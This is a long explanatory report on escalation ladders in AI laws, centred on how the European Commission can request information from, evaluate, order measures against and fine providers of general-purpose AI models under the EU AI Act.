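# Escalation ladders in enacted AI laws: the European Union, California, New York, China, Texas and South Korea compared

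## What an escalation ladder is and how to read one

An escalation ladder is the sequence of steps a law lets an authority take against a company that may be breaking it. The mildest step is usually a question or a request for documents. The authority can then move to heavier steps, such as a warning, an order to correct something, a fine and, under some laws, an order to take a product off the market. Most regulated trades have some version of this, and legislators have recently begun to write ladders for artificial intelligence. The European Union has one in its AI Act, California in SB 53, New York in the RAISE Act and China in its rules on generative AI. Texas and South Korea also have ladders in their AI laws.

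Nursing home regulation in Australia in the 1980s is a simple example. A government team would inspect a home and draft a report on how well it met the official standards. The managers and inspectors argued over the draft, agreed on a plan of improvements, and met again over the next month or two to check the work. Usually that was enough. If a home kept refusing to comply, the government could take heavier measures, up to revoking its licence.

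### The enforcement pyramid

The standard theory of such ladders comes from Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They wanted to settle a long dispute between people who thought companies obey only when threatened and people who trusted persuasion. They proposed a strategy from game theory called tit for tat, in which the regulator begins by cooperating, punishes a company that takes advantage of this, and forgives it once it reforms.

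Ayres and Braithwaite drew the steps as a pyramid of six layers, with persuasion at the base. If persuasion fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, then imposes civil money penalties, then prosecutes, then temporarily shuts the plant or suspends the company's licence, and finally revokes the licence. The size of each layer represents its share of enforcement work, most of which happens at the bottom. These layers were only an example, which they thought might suit workplace safety or nursing homes but would not suit banking. Later writers use the ladder and the pyramid interchangeably. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement*, for example, describes enforcement pyramids as "sanction ladders that have coercion as the last resort".

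An escalation ladder has several steps because a regulator with only one severe sanction can hardly ever use it. An agency whose one real power is to take a television station off the air will find this politically impossible except after the most extraordinary offences, and the station's owners can work that out. A short list of sanctions also leaves gaps. If offences run from A, the slightest, to E, the gravest, and the law provides only two punishments, fitted to C and D, the regulator has no acceptable penalty for A or B, and its heaviest penalty is too light for E, perhaps lighter than the profit from the offence. Companies also have reason to delay. Ayres and Braithwaite, drawing on earlier modelling by Langbein and Kerwin, argue that a rational company will often put off complying even when compliance is cheap, because bargaining postpones the cost and may reduce it. Delay remains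 profitable unless the penalties for holding out increase.

The book's boldest claim is that mild steps work because severe ones stand behind them. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that agencies can "speak more softly when they are perceived as carrying big sticks", and that persuasion weakens if legislators remove the severest sanctions. They had some evidence from a study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies. One group, which they called "benign big guns", had enormous powers but never or hardly ever used them (the central bank could take over other banks, and the drug regulator could keep an expensively developed product off the market). They conceded that the data could not measure how well the agencies achieved their goals, so these unused powers may not be what makes companies comply.

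This makes an unused ladder hard to read. A regulator that has never fined anyone may be getting companies to comply by persuasion, or it may be one that nobody fears. The British water pollution inspectors whom the sociologist Keith Hawkins studied in the 1980s had only very small fines available and relied on bluff, stressing the humiliation of a court appearance and the bad publicity. Companies act on what they believe about the regulator, and that belief can collapse. In 1987 the chairman of the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal complained in public that gaps in its legislation made it "a toothless tiger". The tribunal still had strong powers in other matters, and Ayres and Braithwaite wondered whether those had lost their force too.

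Later research has not settled whether responsive regulation works better than the alternatives. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020) summarises a systematic review that started from more than 1,000 articles and found 30 that had measured performance directly, covering 24 separate cases. Responsive regulation did better than the alternatives in eight cases and worse in six. In the other ten, there was no difference, or the outcome depended on how officials applied it or on other reforms under way at the time. Half of the favourable findings were not quantified. According to the review, escalation seems to work better when an industry knows that the regulator will follow through, and when the two sides deal with each other repeatedly. Authorities that supervise the most advanced AI models are likely to deal repeatedly with the same small group of developers, but they still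 have to convince those developers that they will follow through.

### Six questions to put to a law

A statute may follow the pyramid closely or hardly at all. To compare statutes, one can ask what triggers each step, who takes it, whether the steps must come in order, whether the company can stop the escalation by correcting the problem, whether the authority can act urgently, and what the most severe sanction is.

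An escalation ladder can start with a company's own report of an accident, a complaint, or an official's suspicion. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, describes several EU triggers in its guide to the AI Act. National authorities can ask the European Commission to use its powers, and businesses that build products on a model can complain about the model's developer. A panel of scientists can also send an alert, after which the Commission's AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act. Where a law has few triggers, the authority depends heavily on what the company chooses to tell it.

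The largest difference between the European and American laws is who takes each step. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, require its developer to change or withdraw it, and impose a fine, all by its own decision. A company that objects has to go to court to have the decision undone. Under SB 53, the attorney general of California, the state's chief legal officer, cannot fine anybody and has to file a suit, prove the violation and argue for an amount. The statute, reproduced by the AI-law archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a civil penalty, meaning money owed to the state without a criminal conviction, to be "recovered in a civil action brought only by the Attorney General". Another section of the same code, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17536*, shows the usual procedure, in which public lawyers bring the action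 and the court sets the penalty after weighing the circumstances the parties present.

Who can impose the penalties at the top of a ladder affects how much pressure the lower steps put on a company. When the Commission asks a company for information, it can later fine the company for an incomplete answer. A letter from an attorney general matters mostly because a lawsuit might follow, and lawsuits take staff and time and can fail in public. Companies have good reason to prefer the court route, because a judge with no stake in the case tests the evidence before they pay anything. New York combines the two routes to a small extent. The final text of its law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), allows the large penalties only through a suit by the attorney general, but it lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services fine a developer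 1,000 dollars a day, after notice and a hearing, for failing to file a required disclosure statement or to correct false information in it.

Braithwaite's *Responsive regulation*, a summary of the theory on his own website, describes a presumption, not an absolute rule, that regulators should try the lower strategies until they fail. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, accept much of the theory but object that step-by-step escalation suits some dangers badly, because regulators may need to go straight to the higher levels when a risk is potentially catastrophic. They add that escalating step by step wastes effort on companies already known to ignore advice, and that moving back down is difficult once punishment has soured relations. They also note the counterargument that companies comply more willingly when they feel fairly treated, so regulators should try persuasion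 first wherever possible.

The point about catastrophe matters for AI because the California and New York legislatures wrote their statutes around catastrophic risk. Both define it as the chance that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than a billion dollars of damage. An authority that had to send a letter and wait for a reply before each further step would struggle to deal with such a risk. But letting an authority skip steps gives companies less protection against an official who overreacts.

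An authority that may skip steps and go directly to a fine can still need many months to establish that anyone broke the law. To act urgently, it needs an interim measure or some equivalent from a court. An interim measure is an order that takes effect before the authority has finally established an infringement.

Companies can sometimes stop escalation by correcting the violation. Some laws provide a cure period, during which a company can fix a violation and avoid a penalty. Elsewhere, regulators' enforcement practices have the same effect. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that regulators' enforcement policies often state or imply that a company which followed official guidance need only remedy the failure for the future. According to the paper, this and the difficulty of punishing isolated failures harshly soften what looks like an absolute duty into something closer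 to due diligence. Ayres and Braithwaite favoured plenty of warning and enough time to comply before each new step, because a regulator needs a reputation for justice as well as toughness. But their argument about delay weighs against such leniency, because a company that can always wait for a notice and then correct the problem without penalty loses little by doing nothing until someone notices.

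The ceiling is the most severe step, or the largest fine, that the law allows. According to the pyramid theory, its height affects every step below it. Some ceilings rise with the size of the company. In the EU, the maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum once turnover passes 500 million euros, so a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros risks a fine of up to 600 million. In California, the maximum is one million dollars per violation, however large the company, so the total may depend heavily on how many violations a court finds in one course of conduct. A ceiling can also be something other than a fine, such as an order to withdraw a model, which could cost a developer with billions in revenue far more than a fine would.

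### Training compute and the coverage thresholds

An authority can act only against a company that the law covers, and the EU, California and New York decide which companies are covered partly by training compute. This is the total number of elementary calculations that computers carry out while a model learns from its data. It is counted in floating-point operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication, and written as a power of ten, so 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros. The total rises with the size of the model and the amount of data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, calls training compute a useful proxy for what a model can do because it correlates with performance on standard tests. It is also fairly easy to estimate. When a developer publishes no figure, Epoch AI estimates one from the size of the model and its data, or from the number of chips and how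 long they ran, and uses test results only when those details are missing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), on which the state's legislators drew, treats any such threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what can be measured.

Under the current text of the EU AI Act, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many kinds of task and go into many products) is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Such a model is classed as having systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm tied to the most capable models. Its provider, the company that develops it and places it on the market, then takes on extra duties. The provider may contest the presumption, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose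 AI models* (2025) points out. The Commission may also place a model in the class by its own decision if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent. Providers of general-purpose models outside the class have lighter duties, which the Commission can also enforce.

California and New York set the compute threshold ten times higher, at more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer. Both states define a "large frontier developer" as one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above 500 million dollars in the preceding calendar year. Smaller developers of models above the compute threshold still have to publish reports on new models and notify the state of serious incidents, but the million-dollar penalties in both statutes apply only to large developers. The California State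 Assembly's *SB 53*, a committee analysis of the bill, lists the rise in the revenue threshold from 100 million to 500 million dollars among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns. New York adopted the same two thresholds in an amendment that its governor signed on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and its law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

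A fixed threshold covers more models as developers train with more compute. An early count by Epoch AI found 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 operations, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast between 103 and 306 above that threshold by the end of 2028. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes the figure as an initial threshold that should change with the technology. The Commission can amend it by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the Legislature once a year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the Legislature would have to amend the statute to adopt them.

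## The EU AI Act: from information request to model evaluation

The European Commission controls every step of the EU AI Act's escalation ladder for general-purpose AI models. Article 88, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), gives it exclusive powers to enforce the duties of these models' providers and requires it to entrust the work to its AI Office. The articles on the individual steps sometimes name the AI Office and sometimes the Commission, but under the definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 89*, any reference to the AI Office counts as a reference to the Commission. National market surveillance authorities, which check AI products in each member state, cannot enforce these duties, but they can ask the Commission to use its powers when their own work requires it.

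Providers must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. As the Future of Life Institute explains, providers of open-source models need only adopt the copyright policy and publish the training summary, unless the model has systemic risk.

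### When the powers began

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Article 111, quoted in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply for any model they put on the EU market before 2 August 2025. The dates apply to each model separately, so a company may already have to comply fully for its newest model while an older one is still in transition. The WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, advises providers to work out which date applies to each model and to record their reasons.

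Legislators amended the Act a few days before the enforcement powers began. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, to December 2027 and August 2028. None of its 43 numbered changes to the Act alters Articles 88 to 94 or the transition for older models.

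The Omnibus created separate powers over certain AI systems (finished products such as chatbots). These powers apply mainly where one company or corporate group develops both the product and the model inside it. In those cases, the AI Office can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. Articles 91 and 92, which cover models, do not provide for inspections or interviews. McNeil (2026) reported in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* that the Commission reserves the right to interview company staff, and the clearest legal basis for this is in the rules on AI systems. Many leading developers sell a chatbot that runs on their own model, so both sets of powers apply to them.

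*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure for models, including access to models, outside experts, time limits and the steps leading to a fine. It took effect on 10 August 2026, eight days after the powers it regulates.

### Monitoring, complaints and alerts

Article 89 allows the AI Office to take "the necessary actions" to monitor whether providers comply. The Office does not need to suspect a violation, and the article does not list the methods it may use. This monitoring includes checking whether companies follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document on how to meet their duties. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and names Meta as the most prominent company that has not signed. Signing does not create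 a legal presumption that a company complies, but under the Commission's guidelines, signatories can expect more trust. Other providers can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail.

Most of the monitoring so far has consisted of conversations. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, an FAQ entry, describes "technical compliance dialogues" that the AI Office has held with developers of the most advanced models since 2025. It calls them "a first tool of choice" and adds that the AI Office may use its formal powers where they are not sufficient. These dialogues are close to the persuasion that Ayres and Braithwaite put at the base of their pyramid. However, the AI Office could drop them without any change in the law, because no article requires it to hold such talks before it takes a formal step.

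Downstream providers, meaning companies whose AI products contain the model, can also prompt the AI Office to act. They have a right to complain that the model's provider has broken the rules. A complaint must give the model provider's contact point, describe the facts, identify the provisions concerned and explain why the complainant believes they were violated. The Commission published a complaint form on 31 July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the complainant must sign the form and show that it qualifies as a downstream provider, and it cannot remain anonymous. The Commission promises to treat complaints confidentially, but a business may still hesitate to report a supplier on which its own product depends. That would deprive the AI Office of well-informed complaints. As the Future of Life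 Institute points out, these businesses hold some of the model's documentation and know more about how it works than an ordinary user does.

Neither Article 89 nor the Commission's instructions set a deadline for deciding what to do about a complaint. The complainant receives a reference number, and the AI Office will tell the complainant if the complaint is ineligible or outside the Office's remit. If a complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must let the complainant give its views before closing the proceedings without a fine.

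Members of the public have no direct way to complain to the Commission about a model provider's duties. The Commission has a general form for complaints about AI systems, but its *AI Act complaints tool* excludes complaints about those duties. An individual could instead complain to a national market surveillance authority, which could then ask the Commission to use its powers. The Future of Life Institute thinks the Act can be read to allow this, but acknowledges that this has not yet been confirmed in practice. People who work for or with a provider can report violations anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool.

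The AI Office has to respond faster to the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it on general-purpose models. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel may send a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. An alert on the second ground can lead the Commission to classify the model as having systemic risk. Every alert must include a contact point for the provider, a description of the facts and the panel's reasons.

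At least a simple majority of the panel must support an alert. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Commission appointed 60 experts on 1 June 2026, so 31 would have to agree. If the AI Office decides within its two weeks to use its powers, it must first inform the European AI Board, a body of representatives from the member states. An alert allows the office to act but does not require it to.

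The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a provider for the panel's own work. A third of its members, or 20 people at full strength, must authorise the request and show that it is necessary and proportionate. The AI Office may refuse the request.

### Dialogue and requests for information

The Act lets the AI Office hold a structured dialogue, a formal conversation with the provider, before a request for information and again before a request for access to a model. In the dialogue before access, the AI Office can ask how the company tests the model internally, what safeguards it has against systemic risks and what else it does to reduce them. The Act sets no agenda for the dialogue before a request for information. The provider cannot insist on a dialogue in either case. Articles 91 and 92 do not oblige it to accept an invitation either, although it has a general duty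 to cooperate with the Commission.

Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, even an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the time limit for fining a provider, as does a request for information or access. The limit is five years from the violation, or from the day the conduct ends if it continues. The total cannot exceed ten years, not counting any time the case spends in court. A provider is therefore unlikely to escape a fine by drawing out the talks.

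Article 91 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to request the documents that the Act requires a provider to keep, along with any additional information needed to assess compliance. The Commission does not have to suspect a violation. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and indicate the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider must supply the information and remains fully responsible for it, even if its lawyers send the reply.

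Neither the Act nor the implementing regulation fixes a minimum time for replying. When the Commission sets a deadline, it must take account of the provider's right to be heard and of the need to move the investigation along. It may extend the deadline if the provider gives good reasons before the deadline passes. If a file is unreadable or infected with malware, the Commission treats it as not received, but it must tell the sender promptly and allow reasonable time to fix the problem. The Commission can also arrange to receive information from a provider in real time or close to it. It decides how this will work and for how long, and may invite the provider to propose other methods.

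Christoph wrote in May 2026 that providers were watching to see whether the AI Office would use information requests as routine supervision or save them for exceptional cases. The Office sent the first ones on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who has represented providers in dealings with the Office, reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their extra duties. Asking providers common questions, with additional ones for the most capable models, looks more like routine supervision than a response to particular suspicions.

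The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which is confusing because the Omnibus's rules for AI systems use "simple request" to mean one that the company may decline, although any answer it gives must be correct. Article 91 has no voluntary version, and a provider that ignores a request about its model risks a fine.

### When the AI Office can test a model

A company's documents about its model may be wrong or out of date, so Article 92 of the AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself. Christoph describes the powers to request information, evaluate models and request measures as "designed to escalate in sequence", though the Act's text supports this only in part.

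The AI Office may evaluate any general-purpose model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, but only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, so it has to request information before it can test the model. It may also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate systemic risks at EU level, and for this the Act does not require it to request information from the provider first.

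Christoph's summary gives a qualified alert from the scientific panel as the alternative to insufficient information, but the Act is broader. It allows an investigation of systemic risk "in particular" after an alert, so an alert is a typical occasion for an evaluation but not a requirement. The AI Office can also act on an incident report, a news story or its own concerns.

The sequence therefore gives real protection to providers of less capable models. It protects the largest developers much less, because the AI Office will often be able to present a question about one of their models as a question about systemic risk. That flexibility partly answers Baldwin and Black's objection that regulators should not have to work through every lower step when a risk may be catastrophic. But it also means that the developers with the most valuable secrets have the least assurance that the AI Office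 will try milder methods before it asks for access.

The compliance route is not especially hard for the AI Office to use either. The Act does not define "insufficient", which could cover a refusal to answer, a partial reply, or complete documents that do not settle how the model behaves. For many questions about a model's abilities, no document could. A provider might argue in court that its answers were good enough, but the AI Office makes the initial judgement.

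On both routes the AI Office must first consult the Board, but it does not need the Board's agreement. The implementing regulation also allows the Commission to use its investigative powers before opening proceedings that could lead to a fine.

It is less clear whether the AI Office can demand access to an older model before August 2027. Article 92 makes no exception for older models. But the transition period in Article 111 covers the Act's obligations in general, and a provider could argue that these include the duty to give access.

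### What access the Commission can demand

The Commission asks for access by adopting a decision. The decision must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for refusal. It must also specify the technical means the provider must use, the components the provider must open up, and the conditions for access.

The simplest kind of access is through an application programming interface, or API, the connection that customers' software uses to send text to a model and receive its answers. Evaluators who use an API can observe what the model does but cannot look inside it, and the provider's filters may block some of their questions. Article 92 also mentions source code and "further appropriate technical means and tools". The implementing regulation spells out what these may include. The Commission can ask for:

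- the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while it is running
- internal access, including every level of access that the provider's own employees have.

The regulation gives employee-level access as an example, not an upper limit, but the access must suit the objectives of the evaluation. A dispute about a company's copyright policy would hardly justify a demand for the weights, but a suspicion that someone could easily remove a model's safeguards might. Evaluators with the weights can retrain the model slightly and check whether it then gives dangerous answers, which they could not do through an ordinary API.

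A provider could also grant access but undermine the tests, for instance by slowing the connection so much that evaluators could run only a few hundred questions instead of many thousands. The Commission can therefore set minimum standards for performance, latency (the delay before each answer) and throughput (how many answers the model returns in a given time). The provider must ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes an appropriate evaluation.

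The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging that could record what the evaluators do. The company could otherwise read the test questions in the logs, then work out what the AI Office was looking for or adjust the model to do well on them. But companies also use logs to notice when someone copies the weights or misuses an internal account, so switching them off while outsiders have deep access to the system removes a safeguard. The regulation allows this only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require.

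### Independent experts

The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. It can invite experts to apply, keep the suitable ones on a standing list and pick from that list without any further selection procedure. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or hire evaluators under the EU's procurement rules.

When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any shared ownership, management, staff or resources, any earlier evaluations for the Commission, and any contracts with the provider concerned. It must also consider contracts with other providers, going back at least 12 months. None of these automatically rules a candidate out, and the Commission may need that flexibility. Christoph warns that very few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models, and some of them have probably worked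 for a developer recently. Experts must declare their interests, keep what they learn confidential and follow suitable security protocols throughout their appointment.

A provider can object to an expert but cannot veto one. It may send the Commission reasoned observations if it believes that the expert does not meet the criteria. The Commission may end the appointment if those observations "manifestly and unequivocally" show that the expert falls short, which is hard for a company that can learn little about an expert's other business. The Commission may also end the appointment if a change of circumstances puts the expert's independence in serious doubt, or if the expert fails to protect confidential information. The regulation does not require the evaluation to stop while the Commission considers an objection.

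### Staff and expertise

Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff just before the powers began. Three days later, McNeil reported that the AI Office was taking on an additional 38 people to monitor AI companies. The two figures can't simply be added, because the first is for one unit and the second is for the whole office.

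Either way, the staff is small for the task. Epoch AI's early count was 33 models above the EU's compute threshold, almost one for each member of the 36-person unit. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* separately forecast at least three times as many by the end of 2028. Not all of these models will be on the EU market, but the AI Office also has to supervise providers of less capable models and deal with complaints. The Omnibus added the supervision of AI systems that developers build on their own models, and of AI systems that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines.

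Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission for the same number in an open letter, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). The Czech site expects enforcement to mostly follow complaints until then. In the autumn, Uuk (2026) reported further criticism within the EU of the pace and resourcing of enforcement in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

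Christoph also compares the AI Office with the Commission team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That team had a larger staff and could draw on years of experience in competition cases. It opened formal proceedings against X within months after the law's main duties took effect, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

The Omnibus added a requirement that the AI Office receive "adequate resources", and its recitals call for enough permanent staff with technical expertise. The requirement sets no figure, leaving the amount to the EU's ordinary budget procedure. The Omnibus also allows the AI Office to recover its supervision costs from the makers of AI systems that break the rules, but Articles 91 and 92 contain no similar provision for models.

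The Commission says it has the structures and skills it needs to use its powers, and Mätzler reports that it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. It can also call on the scientific panel and outside evaluators. Requests for information take these people fairly little work, because the AI Office can send similar questions to many companies at once. An evaluation requires specialists to design tests for a particular model, run them and secure their access to it, so a staff shortage is likely to limit evaluations first.

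## The EU AI Act: ordered measures, interim measures and fines

The Commission can use information requests and evaluations to learn what a provider is doing, but not to make it change anything. To bring about changes, it can request measures, up to the withdrawal of a model, and it can impose fines. The Act does not require it to request measures before it imposes fines.

### The three measures in Article 93

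The current text of the law, in the European Commission's *Article 93*, allows the Commission to request three kinds of measure where this is "necessary and appropriate". It can ask a provider to:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the general duties on documentation, copyright and training data, and require providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level
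- restrict the supply of the model on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

These requests work as orders, because the Commission can fine a provider that does not carry them out.

Risk mitigation is the only measure that the Commission cannot request without first evaluating the model. It can request compliance steps on the basis of documents alone. Restriction, withdrawal and recall are the heaviest measures, but they have no precondition of their own. On paper, the Commission could therefore ask a company to take a model off the market without testing it, but would have to test the model before asking for better safeguards. The EU's general principle of proportionality makes withdrawal without testing less likely in practice, because a court would ask why a milder measure was not enough, and the Commission would need evidence to answer.

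The Commission's power to request compliance steps does not cover Article 55, which contains the extra duties for models with systemic risk. These are the duties that matter most for dangerous models. If the developer of a leading model keeps failing to report serious incidents, for example, the Commission cannot use that power to make it start reporting. It can fine the developer for the infringement, evaluate the model and try to substantiate a systemic risk, or ask for a restriction.

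The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems but not for models. Withdrawing a system means stopping its supply, and recalling it means disabling it or getting it back from the businesses that use it. A company that runs a model on its own servers could do both by cutting off its customers in the EU. A company that has published its model's weights can stop offering the download but cannot retrieve the copies others have made.

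Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights that other companies have under the Market Surveillance Regulation, the EU's general law on product checks. A recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* describes these rights as a safeguard when the AI Act's own procedures are not enough. Under the Market Surveillance Regulation, an authority must give the company at least 10 working days to comment before taking a measure, and must state the exact grounds for it. If the matter is too urgent for that, the authority can act immediately, but it must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure.

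### Binding commitments

The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before the Commission requests a measure. During the dialogue, the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments to reduce that risk. The Commission may then make the commitments binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. A company might promise, for example, to keep one of its model's abilities switched off until it has built a better filter. The company avoids a finding that it broke the law, and the Commission gets a safeguard without completing an evaluation.

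Only providers of models with systemic risk can end a matter this way, and only by promising to reduce such a risk. A small provider in a dispute about its copyright policy can correct the policy, but Article 93 does not provide for a decision closing the matter. The Commission may also reject any offer.

It is unclear whether the Commission can fine a company simply for breaking a binding commitment. Article 101 penalises failure to comply with a measure "requested under Article 93", and a company could argue that it had volunteered the commitment. The Digital Omnibus avoids this problem for AI systems by expressly making breach of a binding commitment punishable by a fine (text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

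The Omnibus also requires the AI Office to publish its decisions on commitments and penalties for AI systems, but neither Article 93 nor the implementing regulation requires this for models. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, asked the Commission to publish summaries of its evaluation findings, but the final regulation does not require this either. A developer could therefore settle a serious concern about its model without its customers or outside researchers learning what it had promised.

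### Fines at every step

The ceiling, which is the higher of 3% of worldwide turnover and 15 million euros, applies to four kinds of conduct. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission may impose a fine if the provider intentionally or negligently:

- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act
- failed to comply with a request for documents or information, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information
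- failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93
- failed to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

Fines are therefore available at every step of the ladder. A company that refuses to answer the Commission's questions can be fined even if its model complies with all the rules.

Article 101 is unusual in setting the same maximum fine for a misleading answer as for a violation of the main rules. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its turnover for breaking the main rules but only up to 1% for a misleading answer. The AI Act makes a similar distinction for AI systems. When the maximum for a misleading answer is much lower, a company may be better off concealing a violation, and Article 101 removes that advantage for model providers.

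Few fines are likely to come near the maximum. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the fine proportionate, so one late reply should draw a much smaller fine than months of refusing access. It must also take account of binding commitments and of commitments made under a code of practice. That gives companies some reason to sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, although Article 101 does not set the size of any reduction for signing.

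Proportionality matters especially to small developers. For AI systems, the Act caps fines on small companies at the lower of the percentage and the fixed amount, and the Omnibus extended this rule to somewhat larger firms. Article 101, which covers fines on model developers, has no such rule, so a developer with a turnover of 4 million euros could in theory be fined 15 million.

The Commission can fine a provider for an infringement without first requesting a measure, and Article 101 contains no cure period. A provider that corrects an infringement quickly shortens it and may pay less, but remains liable for the time before the correction. If the provider challenges the fine, the Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase it.

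### The missing daily penalties

A company may prefer to pay a single fine rather than open its model to evaluators. Many EU laws address this with periodic penalty payments, which accumulate until the company complies. In July 2026, for example, the Commission ordered the online marketplace AliExpress to submit an action plan under the Digital Services Act by 20 October. According to Sorainen's *European Legal Update* (2026), AliExpress may face periodic penalty payments if it does not comply with the decision.

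It is doubtful whether the Commission can impose periodic penalty payments on model providers. Article 101 lets it impose fines, but refers to "the fine or periodic penalty payment" when explaining how to set the amount. The implementing regulation repeats the phrase in its rules on time limits. Uuk points out that neither text gives the grounds, the procedure or the maximum for such payments, whereas the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act (the EU's law on the largest digital companies) have express provisions on them.

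The phrase is probably left over from drafting. When legislators wanted daily penalties for AI systems in 2026, they wrote a complete power to impose them in Article 75c, which the Omnibus added, but they did not change Article 101. Article 75c lists seven things that the AI Office can use daily penalties to compel a company to do, such as answering an information request or submitting to an inspection. The maximum appears to be 5% of the company's average daily turnover for each day. EU law requires a clear legal basis for a penalty, so a court is unlikely to accept one that rests on a passing reference. Uuk asked the Commission to fill the gap in the implementing regulation, but an implementing regulation probably could not create a new penalty.

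The difference could matter for a developer that sells a chatbot running on its own model. With a turnover of 20 billion euros, it would risk about 2.7 million euros a day for defying a formal order for information about the chatbot. It would risk a fine of up to 600 million euros for ignoring a similar request about the model, but only after the Commission had completed the full fining procedure. The Commission could treat a longer refusal as a graver infringement, or send a new request and start again. Both take time, so the company would have an incentive to delay, as Ayres and Braithwaite described.

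### From opening proceedings to a decision

The European Commission's implementing regulation sets out the procedure for imposing a fine. The Commission may open proceedings over any of the conduct listed in Article 101. The regulation does not specify how strong the Commission's suspicions must be to open proceedings or how soon it must finish them.

If the Commission believes it has a case, it sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply in writing and submit evidence. The Commission sets the exact deadline and can extend it, as it can for information requests. It may ignore anything that arrives after the deadline.

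The reply may not exceed 50 pages of 4,700 characters each, or 235,000 characters in total. Annexes do not count toward the limit if they serve only as evidence and are proportionate in number and length. The regulation does not provide for an oral hearing.

The March 2026 draft allowed a minimum of only 14 days, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, asked for at least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases, which it described as the standard in EU competition law. It also wanted the Commission to be able to waive the page limit. The final text partly grants the request for more time and leaves the page limit unchanged.

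Three weeks is still short, because the provider must both study the evidence and write its defence in that time. It cannot see the Commission's file until it receives the preliminary findings. A provider that has already answered several requests for information will know what the investigation is about, but not which documents from other companies the Commission intends to use against it.

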